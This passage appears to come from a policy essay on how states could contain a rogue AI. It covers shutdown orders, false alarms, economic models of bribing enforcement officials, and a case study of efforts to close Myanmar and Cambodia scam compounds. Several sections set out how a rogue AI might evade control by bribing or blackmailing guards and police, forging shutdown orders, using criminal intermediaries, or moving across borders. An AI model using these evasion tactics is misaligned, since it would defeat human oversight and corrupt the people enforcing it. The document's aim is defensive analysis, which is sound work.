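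No state can act faster than a program that needs 13 minutes to copy itself. But the copy is only useful if a suitable machine is available to run it, and the AI's physical projects can go no faster than deliveries and construction. If a laboratory takes two months to equip, police have time to get an ordinary warrant. Cutting the site's data line first also gives them more time.

### False alarms and misuse

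The faster officials can act, the more often they will stop something harmless. Suppose that one of 10,000 data centres hosts a rogue AI. A detection method identifies the guilty site 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag about

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 innocent sites,

so a flagged site has only about a 1 percent chance of being the right one. Officials who cut the power at every flagged site would cause a great deal of damage to stop one AI. They would do better to use the warning as a reason to send an inspector.

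Officials can also jump to conclusions. The Homeland Security Secretary, who would hold the new emergency power, suggested that AI could be behind the Microsoft outage of November 2026, which the company traced to a software defect. His suggestion had no legal effect, but an order based on the same suspicion could have shut down a service that millions of people used.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, expects officials to misuse the power more often than they use it well. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Governments abroad have cut off the internet during protests and elections in the name of public order, which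 gives some support to his worry about misuse. His point about speed is weaker, since the June order took effect within hours, though the company cooperated.

Courts can correct a bad order, but often too late to undo the harm it caused. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge suspended the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued a new one with the same effect. *The Law of Stop* reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

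Shutting down a machine can be dangerous even when the people doing it follow instructions. In July 2013 firefighters put out a fire on a parked locomotive at Nantes in Quebec and shut down its electrical system, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train, loaded with crude oil, rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Switching off an AI that had taken over part of a water or power system could pose the same problem, so someone would need to be ready to run the equipment by hand.

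Perez would let an agency order infrastructure companies to stop a specified AI activity when serious harm is imminent. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, which would be open to prompt review and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar review process, with 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and a decision within five days, but it sets no time limit on the order. In both, the review comes after the stop, which suits an emergency provided the agency preserves the data and can reverse what it did.

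Companies that receive an order also have to know it is genuine. In one case Perez describes, an agent deleted its own files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A rogue AI could forge an order in the same way, to shut down the systems looking for it or to send police to the wrong building. Checking each order by phone with a known official would take a few minutes and stop most forged orders from working.

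## What if the AI bribes the people who carry out the checks?

Even a genuine order to raid a warehouse depends on several people. A judge signs the warrant, officers drive to the building, an engineer disconnects the power, and a guard watches the seized servers. A rogue AI with money could try to pay any of them to delay, look away or warn its helpers. Successful bribes would weaken the host state's main advantage over foreign companies, which is that it has people on the spot.

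### The price of an honest official

Most officials refuse bribes at least partly because they would lose a good job if they were caught. Two American economists, Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, turned this idea into a model, which Olken's *Corruption Lecture* presents in a simple form. An official earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in his next-best job. If he takes a bribe *b*, there is a chance *p* that his employer catches and dismisses him, which leaves him with *v*. Otherwise he keeps both the wage and the bribe. Taking the bribe pays if

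p × v + (1 − p) × (w + b) > w,

which is the same as

b > p × (w − v) ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose a customs officer earns 1,000 a month, could earn 400 elsewhere and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. The smallest bribe that pays is

0.3 × 600 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 257.

Another officer earns 500, could also earn 400 elsewhere and has only a 5 percent chance of being caught. For him, the figure is

0.05 × 100 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.

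The first officer earns twice as much as the second but costs about fifty times as much to bribe, because he has more to lose and is more likely to lose it. When a government stops paying wages and stops auditing its officials, they become cheap to bribe because they have less to lose and are less likely to be caught.

The model covers a single month, but a dismissed officer also loses his future wages. If both men expected to keep their jobs for ten more years, each would lose 120 times as much by being dismissed, ignoring interest, and the smallest bribes would rise to about 30,900 and 630. For an officer who doubts that the government will pay him after this month, the smallest bribe stays at the one-month figure. The prospect of prison raises the smallest bribe, because it makes being caught much worse than having to find another job.

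Pride and conscience also raise the price of a bribe. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, include a "dishonesty cost", the amount needed to overcome an official's dislike of being corrupt. If that amount is 1,000 for both officers, the smallest bribes in the one-month example become 1,257 for the well-paid officer and 1,005 for the badly paid one, so the two are almost equally expensive to bribe. But jobs with many opportunities for bribery may attract people who don't much mind being corrupt.

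An officer who is threatened with harm for refusing may accept a small bribe or none. In the first example, he would lose 0.3 × 600 = 180 on average by cooperating, so a threat that worries him more than losing 180 makes a bribe unnecessary. Maritime Professional reports that traffickers use both intimidation and bribery to get help from port workers.

The evidence supports the model, in which wages and detection work together. In 1996 Buenos Aires cracked down on corrupt purchasing in its hospitals. Olken and Pande report that the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15 percent in the first nine months and later settled about 10 percent below their old level. The purchasing officers' pay made no difference when the checks were strictest, but after the checks eased, hospitals with better-paid officers got lower prices.

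Studies of pay alone give less clear results. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, calls the evidence mixed. *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), published by the International Monetary Fund, finds less corruption in developing countries with better-paid civil servants. It also describes a model in which pay hardly matters because the possible bribes are so much larger than wages. A rogue AI that had stolen or earned a fortune could offer bribes that large.

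### Customs officers, engineers, guards and police

The best-documented cases come from ports, where drug smugglers have long paid for help. Gerrit G. worked in the customs department that chose which containers to screen at Rotterdam. Criminals paid him 7.5 percent of the value of the drugs he let through, according to DutchNews' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role* (2017). NL Times' *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port* (2017) reports that the court found him guilty over two shipments containing 3,400 kilograms of cocaine. Prosecutors put his proceeds at €3.5 million or more, according to Customs Today (2017). The Daily Herald's *Prison for corrupt Customs officer* adds that the court also sentenced one of the men who paid him to ten years, for offences that included importing cocaine, and two others to four and three years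 for bribery.

Smugglers also pay people with much less authority. A port worker in Rotterdam was sentenced to six years for taking bribes to influence where containers were placed, in a case involving 1,150 kilograms of cocaine. The court called him "a small link in a larger whole", according to NL Times' *Port worker gets 6 years for cocaine trafficking* (2019). In Antwerp, a security officer turned the port's cameras away while smugglers brought in 455 kilograms. The Brussels Times' *Security officer goes from acquittal to four years in prison* reports that an appeal court gave him four years in prison and a €16,000 fine. A guard at an evidence store holding seized servers could turn its cameras away too.

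An AI that imports ordinary goods may not need to bribe anyone at a port. EU ports handle more than 90 million containers a year, and officers can physically inspect only 2 to 10 percent of them, according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*. A container of camera drones would therefore usually pass without inspection, and a bribe would only add someone who could report the shipment. Bribery becomes more useful once customs officers are told to look for the AI's deliveries.

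A rogue AI's dealings with a power company would most closely resemble those of an illegal cryptocurrency mine, since both run rows of computers that use a suspicious amount of electricity. In Malaysia, two men paid an employee of the national power company 15,000 ringgit, a few thousand US dollars, not to act against them for stealing electricity. The Star's *Bitcoin miners fined RM75,000, jailed 14 days each for bribing TNB employee* (2022) reports that each man was fined five times the bribe and jailed for two weeks. The operator of a profitable mine might treat such a mild punishment as a business expense.

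Some utility staff in rich countries are corrupt too. Two former managers of the New York utility National Grid were each sentenced to a year and a day in prison for taking bribes worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from companies to which they had steered contracts, according to *Two Former Managers of National Grid Sentenced to Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Steering contracts is easier to hide than refusing to disconnect a customer, which the police would notice if they were waiting outside the building.

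Bribes to police vary widely in size. In Aceh, Indonesia, researchers dressed as drivers' assistants rode on more than 300 truck journeys and saw over 6,000 illegal payments, mostly to police at checkpoints and officials at weigh stations. Olken and Pande give the usual payment as 50 cents to a dollar, sometimes in cigarettes. The law required heavily overloaded trucks to unload and their drivers to go to court, but almost all the drivers paid a bribe and drove on. In New York, cocaine dealers paid a police officer, Michael Dowd, thousands of dollars a week for protection. A judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 1994.

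These cases show that officials in every kind of post a rogue AI might target have taken bribes somewhere. They don't show how often officials accept, because we mostly hear about the ones who were caught. Some accusations also fail. An Antwerp customs officer was sentenced to five years after police read encrypted messages indicating that a drug lord had bribed the officer. An appeal court later acquitted the officer because there was too little evidence, according to the Brussels Times' *Customs officer convicted of importing drugs and passive corruption acquitted on appeal*.

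### When a whole office protects the site

A single corrupt officer gives an AI unreliable protection, because an honest colleague may take over the file when he goes on holiday, changes shifts or gets promoted. An office where most staff take bribes is much more useful to the AI, since they can warn the site of raids, lose complaints and punish anyone who objects.

Bribing an office also becomes cheaper as more of its members become corrupt. Olken's lecture extends the model by letting an official's risk of being caught depend on colleagues. In the simplest version, that risk equals the share of colleagues who are honest. For the officer who earns 1,000 a month and could earn 400 elsewhere, the smallest bribe worth taking falls quickly as that share drops.

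| Colleagues who take bribes | Chance of being caught | Smallest bribe that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 5,400 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 600 |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 67 |

Two offices with the same pay and rules could therefore remain different, one honest and one corrupt. Olken points out that a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects in this model. The same should be true of a temporary surge in bribes, so a rogue AI might overpay the first few officials and then bribe the rest for less. But Olken and Pande say that researchers still have to test whether real offices get stuck this way.

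Kazakhstan shows how far such protection can go. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports that, according to the state's financial investigators, power companies in the east of the country secretly supplied mining farms for two years with electricity meant for homes and public services, for an illegal profit of 9 billion tenge. An earlier nationwide inspection had found more than a hundred illegal mines, and OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* says their operators included a former head of the national police's drug crime department and a former chairman of the state gas company. A local engineer might hesitate to disconnect a mine run by such a man, even without a bribe.

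Yet the central government could still shut mines down when it wanted to. In three days in February 2022, mobile teams from the energy ministry and law enforcement stopped 34 illegal sites using 202 megawatts, according to Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. That is an average of

202 ÷ 34 ≈ 6 megawatts per site,

or enough for about 600 of the 10-kilowatt servers in the warehouse example. Forkast reports that 55 of 106 illegal miners in a round of inspections stopped voluntarily and the authorities shut down the other 51. A rogue AI would be less likely to stop voluntarily.

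Ultramining's *Court sentences officials over mining at Butyrka prison* (2026), a report from a trade website, says that a deputy head and an engineer of the Moscow detention centre set up a cryptocurrency mining farm in its psychiatric unit. Because people in charge of the guarded building were running the machines, nobody had to bribe a guard to keep visitors away. Internal security officers eventually found the equipment, and a court sentenced the main defendant to two years and ten months of forced labour.

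Bribes can also buy protection at the top of a state. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and news organisations to support the government. Olken and Pande cite payments of $3,000 to $50,000 a month to politicians and about as much to judges. One television station received up to $1.5 million a month. The much higher price suggests that Montesinos valued silencing the press more than any one vote or verdict, since an independent station could have exposed everyone else he had paid.

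Protecting a site becomes harder if several authorities can each act against it. Suppose that police, customs, tax inspectors, the fire service and a national agency could each send someone into the warehouse, and that each has a 50 percent chance of taking a bribe. If their decisions are independent, the AI has only a

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

chance of buying all five. But if it needs to bring in one crate and can choose among five ports with the same odds, it has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one corrupt port. Officials who answer to the same corrupt governor don't decide independently, so five agencies under him may protect the public no better than one.

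Olken and Pande explain that officials who can each block the same transaction may demand more in total bribes than a single official would, whereas officials who can each approve it compete and charge less. In Indonesia, as more districts became able to allow illegal logging, logging increased and wood became cheaper. A state that wanted to make bribery more expensive for a rogue AI would let many agencies inspect a building but few approve its imports.

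### What changes when an AI is paying

There is no known case of an AI bribing an official, so the points below are inferred from human bribery and from what AI agents have done elsewhere. A rogue AI might be more patient than a human criminal, and it wouldn't fear prison. It could spend months learning which officers were in debt or angry with their employers, then approach many of them at once under different names.

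Approaching many officials is risky, though. If each has a 10 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

One official's report of an offered bribe may not expose the AI's whole effort if the police treat it as ordinary bribery. It becomes much more useful if every agency sends such reports to one office, where somebody can notice that twenty officials received similar messages about the same street.

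Payment is another weak point. A bank transfer to a customs officer creates a record that names him, and the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the tokens. Cash leaves less evidence, but an AI would need people to deliver it and to meet officials who refuse to discuss a crime by phone. Police could arrest these intermediaries as accomplices.

Human criminals also rely on intermediaries. Belgian prosecutors say that Steven V., an Antwerp freight forwarder, took part in several cocaine shipments through two of them. Roel (2026), in *Antwerpse expediteur bood drugsmilieu "abonnement" van ton per maand aan*, reports that he allegedly offered criminals a "subscription" for €100,000 a month. The court has yet to rule. If the allegation is true, a rogue AI could pay for an existing service instead of corrupting anyone itself. It would then depend on professional criminals, who might cheat it or betray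 it to the police.

The AI and the official couldn't easily trust each other. An anonymous stranger who offers money by message could be an undercover investigator, so a careful official should be suspicious. The AI can't check whether an intermediary handed over the whole bribe. Human gangs often enforce such bargains with violence, but an AI would have to hire people for that too. It could, however, threaten to publish proof of an official's first bribe if he refused to help again.

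Keeping such proof would also be dangerous for the AI. Montesinos kept signed contracts from people he bribed and videotapes of them accepting the money, and these records became public after Fujimori's government fell. A raid on a rogue AI's servers might reveal every official it had paid. Investigators would have to treat the records with care, because an AI could easily fake records of payments to honest officers to get them suspended. The Antwerp acquittal shows that a criminal's message claiming to have bribed someone can be too weak to convict that person.

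Officials may also not know what they are protecting. Many who would help a smuggler for money might refuse to protect an AI that could harm their own families. Telling them what it is therefore raises the dishonesty cost in Olken and Pande's model, and unlike raising wages, it costs almost nothing. It would be less effective with officials who thought the warning was exaggerated or were too afraid of the AI's helpers to refuse.

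### Making officials harder to buy

One common safeguard is to require two people for any important step, such as opening the evidence store or restoring a site's power. If one officer in five would take a bribe and the two decide independently, the AI can buy both only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent

of the time. Partners who have worked together for years are unlikely to be so independent, especially if one has authority over the other. Rotation, which regularly moves staff to new posts or partners, makes it harder for them to build up trust and makes each bribe useful for a shorter time. The economist Klaus Abbink tested this idea in a laboratory game in 2004 and found less bribery when players changed partners every round. A game with students is weak evidence about frightened police officers, and rotation can't help much if the replacements come from the same corrupt office.

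The evidence for audits is much better. In an Indonesian experiment, Olken randomly chose some villages that were building roads and told them that government auditors would certainly come, while the others had a 4 percent chance of an audit. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost. In the villages with a 4 percent chance, about 28 percent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this to about 19 percent.

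That is a real improvement, but a lot of theft remained even in villages that knew an inspector was coming. Auditors found faults in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most were paperwork faults that wouldn't prove a crime. Officials who feared an audit also gave more of the work to relatives. At a rogue AI's warehouse, an auditor would have to count the seized disks and compare them with the original list, because confirming that the police filled in the right forms would be little use.

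A reward for reporting bribes can make even badly paid officials expensive. Suppose the officer receives *r* if he reports an offer. Accepting the bribe now pays only if

b > (p × (w − v) + r) ÷ (1 − p).

With a reward of 5,000, the smallest bribe worth taking rises from 257 to 7,400 for the first officer and from 5 to about 5,270 for the second, even though the second is still poorly paid and rarely audited. A foreign government could fund the reward, which would let outsiders strengthen a physical check without sending anyone. It would have to pay promptly and protect people who came forward.

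Rewards can also encourage false accusations, and an AI could produce convincing fake evidence for them. Evidence from real offices is limited. Brazil began paying tax officials bonuses for catching evaders in 1989, and Olken and Pande cite an estimate that fines per inspection then rose by 75 percent. But there was no comparison group, and a tax inspector who finds unpaid taxes does not take the same risk as a policeman who informs on his commander.

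Outside investigators are the most promising defence against a corrupt office, because their jobs don't depend on the people they investigate. New York's police department received complaints about Michael Dowd for years, but police from neighbouring Suffolk County made the arrest. Foreign inspectors can also help. When countries hired foreign firms to check the value and type of imports before shipment, import duty collection rose by 15 to 30 percentage points within five years, according to a study that Olken and Pande describe. The inspectors' reports gave the government figures that its own customs officers could not alter.

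All these defences can weaken with time. An attendance scheme for nurses in India stopped working within 18 months, after local health officials began excusing many more absences. In Rotterdam, better security made some older smuggling methods less common, but traffickers turned to smaller shipments, inland depots and digital systems. RAND's *Cocaine trafficking through seaports* found that the risk of corruption in Rotterdam was spread across terminal, logistics, maintenance and IT jobs, while in Le Havre it was concentrated among the dockers, who control how containers move. A guard rota that works in one place might therefore miss the people most at risk of being bribed in another.

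Outside investigators also need somebody honest inside the country. In January 2026 the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which investigates fraud against the EU, had seven places searched and three people arrested in a case at the port of Antwerp. EPPO's *Investigation Steamboat* (2026) says that an Antwerp judge supervised the operation. A customs official and two company managers are suspected of a fraud that cost more than €11.3 million in import duties, though nobody has been convicted. According to VATupdate's *EPPO Uncovers €11.3 Million Customs Fraud and Corruption at Port of Antwerp* (2026), the case began with a complaint from Belgian Customs. If a rogue AI had bribed the customs service, the judge and the police, there might have been no complaint, and even if foreign prosecutors had learned of the fraud, they would have had nobody in Antwerp to make the arrests.

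## What happened when outsiders tried to shut down the scam compounds in Myanmar?

Chinese syndicates run online fraud from walled compounds full of computers along Myanmar's border with Thailand, on land that armed militias control. Foreign investigators have known for years where the criminals are, but have had almost nobody there to arrest them. Since February 2025, Thailand, China, the United States and several American companies have tried to close the compounds with power cuts, export bans, satellite shutdowns, sanctions and pressure on Myanmar's army. This is the closest existing test of whether outsiders can stop a computer-based operation in a place the state doesn't govern.

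### The militias and their tenants

A large compound looks like a gated industrial estate, with offices, dormitories and shops behind high walls. The people inside pose online as lovers or investment advisers and talk strangers into sending them cryptocurrency. Many were lured abroad by false job offers and are beaten if they miss their targets. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) counts 102 suspected sites in the country. *Scam centres growing 'exponentially' despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that at least 120,000 people are trapped in them.

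Myanmar's scam industry grew out of border casinos and spread after the army seized power in 2021 and civil war followed. *Scamland Myanmar* (2025), a study by the Australian research institute ASPI, calls the country the epicentre of the industry.

Two militias of the Karen, an ethnic group in eastern Myanmar, hold most of the land where the compounds stand. The Karen Border Guard Force, which now calls itself the Karen National Army, is allied with Myanmar's military. According to WTOP News' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026), the US Treasury says this militia leased land to the syndicates and guarded KK Park, one of the largest compounds. The Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA) holds territory farther south. Both militias deny protecting the fraud.

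C4ADS (2025), an American research group, says that the compounds pay the Karen National Army for protection and that the militia reportedly shares the money with Myanmar's military. If so, the military profits from leaving the compounds open, though it is the only national institution strong enough to clear them.

### Thailand switches off the power

Militias protected the compounds, but their land had little infrastructure, so the compounds got electricity and internet from Thailand. Brunwasser notes in *Final crackdown?* that high-tech crime in undeveloped territory depends on the infrastructure of a more developed state. Thailand could therefore cut off both services without crossing the border.

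Thailand finally acted after the abduction of a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, frightened Chinese tourists away. On the morning of 5 February 2025, the Thai electricity authority cut 20.37 megawatts to five places in Myanmar, according to The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025). Thailand also cut telecommunications and banned eleven kinds of exports to the area: fuel, engine oil, generators, solar panels, batteries, inverters, cables, new mobile phones, other mobile devices, hardware and software.

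The fuel ban should have mattered more than the power cut. Replacing all 20.37 megawatts with diesel generators would take about four road tankers of fuel a day, as at the 20-megawatt site in the earlier example. The same lines also served ordinary towns, so the compounds needed less fuel than that, but they still needed a steady supply.

The scam compounds seem to have had time to prepare when Thailand cut their power. A reporter who visited Shwe Kokko, a large compound, on the night of the cut found the lights on, according to RFA's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). The Thai prime minister had announced the decision a day earlier, and a militia officer said people already relied on generators and solar panels because of intermittent cuts in previous months. In the border town of Payathonzu, a resident said big generators had arrived over the previous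 two days. The scam centres there kept working, while local businesses had to stop.

Brunwasser found fuel shortages, higher prices and fewer shoppers around Myawaddy, the main town near the compounds. The syndicates could presumably outbid their neighbours for the remaining fuel. One market trader thought the measure was for show, and said she hadn't had electricity for more than two years anyway.

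Raids that followed Chinese demands in early 2025 released more than 7,000 workers, but a senior Thai police official thought up to 100,000 might still be in the compounds, according to The Japan Times (2025). Satellite images showed rapid building work at several sites only weeks later. C4ADS examined images of 21 known compounds near Myawaddy and found that 14 had built or expanded since January 2025. Some also had new solar panels (Kinetz, 2025, *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*).

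Thailand had already cut power to Myawaddy in 2023, when a supply contract with the Myanmar authorities expired, but the cut didn't last. Pinkaew Laungaramsri, a professor at Chiang Mai University, told Brunwasser that the compounds had backup power, that Thai institutions didn't coordinate, and that a network of interests pushed for reconnection. She said the network included the syndicates, legitimate businesses, electricity brokers, the Border Guard Force and some Thai officials, who lost income while the power was off.

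Thailand could cut the power without Myanmar's permission, but the cut still depended on honest Thai officials. An AI could try to bribe people on either side of the border to restore its electricity.

### Satellite dishes, then cables

After Thailand cut their internet lines, the compounds turned to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Photographs showed nearly 80 dishes on one roof. Starlink was Myanmar's largest internet provider by early July 2025, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Myanmar scam centers booming despite crackdown, using Musk's Starlink* (2025). At Qingsong Park, a newer compound, the Centre for Information Resilience saw what looked like Starlink equipment on some unfinished buildings.

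In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink units near suspected compounds. Two months later Kinetz found at least two compounds still online. At one, an employee said three of his company's units had stopped working but a fourth still worked. The Associated Press (AP) gave SpaceX the locations of both compounds and received no reply.

By June 2026 at least 25 more sites had appeared deeper inside Myanmar. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* reports that devices at 13 of them connected through Starlink between early March and the end of May, so compounds can evidently replace terminals they lose.

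The Starlink shutdowns eventually disrupted the scammers' internet access. In August 2026, local sources told the Karen Information Center that scammers south of Myawaddy were giving up on Starlink after deactivations and very slow connections the month before. They had been paying 100,000 to 300,000 baht for a terminal that normally costs about 30,000, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. One resident said a paid-up connection could barely support two phones.

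SpaceX's cutoff of its satellite internet service is the best evidence from Myanmar that a foreign provider can make a service nearly useless in militia territory, although that evidence comes from a few anonymous witnesses. The cutoff took about nine months from SpaceX's first announcement, and the scammers replaced the satellite link with fibre-optic cable from Myawaddy.

Some cables come straight from Thailand. In March 2026 Thai authorities found internet lines running through pipes under the Moei River, which forms the border. In October they found another line at Three Pagodas Pass, beside Payathonzu. It ran 350 metres from a village house into Myanmar and carried about 6 terabytes a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thai cops bust 'audacious' cross-border fiberoptic cable running to Myanmar scam compound*. A suspect had reportedly received 700 baht a day, about $20, for letting the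 cable pass through his home.

That cable could have carried a one-terabyte AI model six times a day. The Thai authorities could act against the cable because one end was in Thailand, but they did not find it until 20 months after their government had ordered the connections cut. Even though the compound was abroad, they needed someone to visit the house.

### What American companies still supplied

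An AP investigation in June 2026 found American technology at almost every stage of the fraud. Scammers used two software packages that included several AI models, most prominently OpenAI's ChatGPT. The software translated messages, helped invent characters and tracked each worker's output. A former worker said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift.

AP also analysed 202,013 internet connections from devices at four compounds. American-registered companies, including AT&T, Oracle and Cogent Communications, carried about one in five, according to WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026). The sample covers only devices that revealed their location, and some fraudulent advertising traffic may remain in it, so the true share could be higher or lower. AP found no evidence that the companies had broken the law.

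Outsiders were able to link traffic to particular buildings without entering them. They used location data that came from the commercial advertising market and was obtained by a charity, the International Justice Mission. But the network companies said they couldn't see what their customers were sending, and a device's location doesn't show whether its user is committing fraud.

Companies can do a lot at once when somebody organises them. In May 2026 an American government task force spent four days working with Meta, SpaceX, Google and others. Together they disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, shut down servers and seized satellite terminals. OpenAI later banned three accounts after AP shared its findings.

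But the task force relied on voluntary cooperation. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told AP that companies have little reason to spend money on preventing scams when facilitating them costs nothing. If he is right, the compounds survived partly because outsiders hadn't fully used their remote powers. Better laws could lead them to use those powers more fully.

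### The steamroller and the 604 phones

Two raids in late 2025 allow a comparison between forces that entered the compounds with different aims.

Myanmar's army announced on 20 October that it had raided the KK Park scam compound, and spent weeks demolishing it. By 13 December, officials said they had demolished 413 buildings and would clear the remaining 222. The government called the first wave of demolition complete, but investigators at Myanmar Witness, who work from satellite images, counted 31 flattened buildings and at least 78 partly damaged ones from that wave.

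The two counts cover different periods, so they don't prove that the army invented the rest. But Kinetz reports that most of the buildings still looked wholly or partly intact on 4 December, nine days before the date of the official figure. Heavy machinery had often left roofs and floors in place, so one investigator suspected that somebody meant to reuse the buildings.

The people had mostly gone by then. Workers told investigators that their bosses had received warnings, and a few hundred people reportedly moved to a compound three kilometres away while the operation was under way. One worker said that her company took dozens of staff, its computers and its Wi-Fi equipment to a nearby compound to restart a gold investment scam. Only about 1,500 people had left through official channels in Thailand by mid-December. KK Park may have held as many as 25,000, so that is about

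1,500 ÷ 25,000 = 6 percent.

Some of KK Park's devices came online again in January 2026 at a new site near Hpakalu. Eric Heintz of the International Justice Mission thought the damage would stop anyone from restarting there on the same scale, but he didn't know whether the work would move elsewhere.

A month after the KK Park raid, fighters of the Karen National Union (KNU), a rebel group at war with the army, stormed another compound, Shunda Park, where about 3,000 people were working. The rebels collected 604 phones, along with computers, bank cards and other evidence, and gave them to the Thai authorities. The FBI sent staff to help examine the material and interview former workers. Hogan and colleagues report that investigators identified the Chinese operators, and that police in Thailand later arrested two alleged ringleaders who were apparently on their way from Cambodia back to Myanmar.

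Myanmar state television showed a steamroller crushing rows of scammers' computers. A KNU spokesman accused the army of destroying evidence to hide who controlled the business. A state newspaper called such claims "astonishing" and said officials had properly collected all the evidence.

The steamroller would have had one advantage against a rogue AI, which can't run from a crushed disk. But investigators got names through the rebels' method, and in an AI case they might get the addresses of other copies. A response team would want to extract that information before destroying the disks.

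Shunda Park also shows how much foreign investigators could do once somebody had brought them evidence they had not been able to collect themselves. Jason Tower of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, said, "we need someone on the ground to work with". But the KNU had its own reason to take the area from an enemy militia, and its fighters came across the compound while doing so. Other compounds in that militia's territory have continued to grow.

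### Moving down the border

The army's campaign continued in 2026, and scammers kept relocating. State media said in November that demolition teams had destroyed 90 percent of the six-storey buildings used for fraud and gambling in Shwe Kokko and 30 percent of the five-storey ones, but did not say how many buildings there were in total. At about the same time, suspected scammers were leaving for Payathonzu, roughly 230 kilometres south of Myawaddy. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) reports that they paid at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) per person at three checkpoints. Soldiers and members of both militias reportedly took the money.

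An earlier move to the same town began in mid-July, after the army warned the DKBA's leaders, according to Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure*. An official warning to a militia may therefore give the scam operators who rent from it time to move.

The United States had sanctioned both militias during 2025. In November 2026 it also sanctioned the DKBA's commander and the colonel responsible for security around Three Pagodas Pass, according to The Standard's *US sanctions Myanmar armed group leader over scam links* (2026). It froze their assets and banned Americans from dealing with them. By then Tower was calling the pass a "major expansion area" for the compounds.

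Tower also describes mobile sites in the jungle with temporary buildings, portable walls, generators and satellite internet. Operators can take them apart if anyone approaches. The pressure has made the sites smaller and harder to watch. This may reduce their output, but it doesn't help investigators find them.

### Why near Thailand and not China?

The researcher Xu Peng has done fieldwork on Myanmar's borders with China and Thailand since 2018 and thinks differences in border control help explain where the compounds ended up. On the Chinese side, police check identity cards on the roads into the border counties and ask outsiders why they have come. Buyers of SIM cards must register their real names, and officials watch money transfers closely. On the Thai side, Xu Peng passed three checkpoints on the way to the border town of Mae Sot, where officers let travellers through after a quick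 look at their documents.

According to The Standard's *Why online scam operations are flourishing in war-torn Myanmar*, many compounds near China have closed, while those in Karen State have multiplied. One reason is that recruiters bring workers to the Karen State compounds on Thai roads that refugees, aid workers and traders also use, and most people would want those roads to stay open to them.

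China also prosecuted the owners. In October 2026 a Chinese court sentenced three members of the Wei family's gang to death, according to CBS News' *China sentences 3 people to death for running brutal scam centers*. Chinese state television said the gang had run 14 large compounds in Kokang, a region of Myanmar on the Chinese border. China had already executed members of two other Kokang families earlier that year.

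The northern case can't show what border checks would have achieved alone, because control on the ground also changed. Rebels captured Kokang's capital in January 2024, and Myanmar handed several leading members of the families to China that month. Chinese courts could try them only after that. The stricter border probably did make the compounds' business harder.

A neighbouring state can still make the land across the border less useful to a rogue AI by controlling the roads, cables and money on its own side. The AI could then move to a different border, as some of the scammers did.

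### Cambodia's police could enter

Cambodia's government, unlike Myanmar's, has police who can reach most of the country. It began a nationwide campaign against scam compounds in July 2025 and later said it had acted against more than 250 sites. In August 2026 it announced that none remained.

Amnesty International found 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) adds that Amnesty saw evidence of state intervention at only 24 sites. The government may have counted small offices that Amnesty would not call compounds, and some of the rise could come from better research or from large operations splitting up. Neither would explain why well-known compounds stayed open.

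Powerful people had money in the business. The Star's *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that a gambling empire controlled by a Cambodian tycoon was the landlord of a compound at O'Smach, on the Thai border. ABC Color's *Un juego psicológico* (2026) reports that journalists who entered an O'Smach compound after Thai bombing had emptied it found rooms made to look like police stations from Brazil, Australia and other countries. Local police would hardly have needed an intelligence agency's help to notice that something was wrong.

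Critics say the campaign mostly closed buildings and detained workers while leaving the owners alone. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, describes bosses moving to hotels and apartments in Cambodia and abroad. In October 2026, police in Vietnam charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen over a scam operation in a rented hotel that used equipment and data brought from Cambodia.

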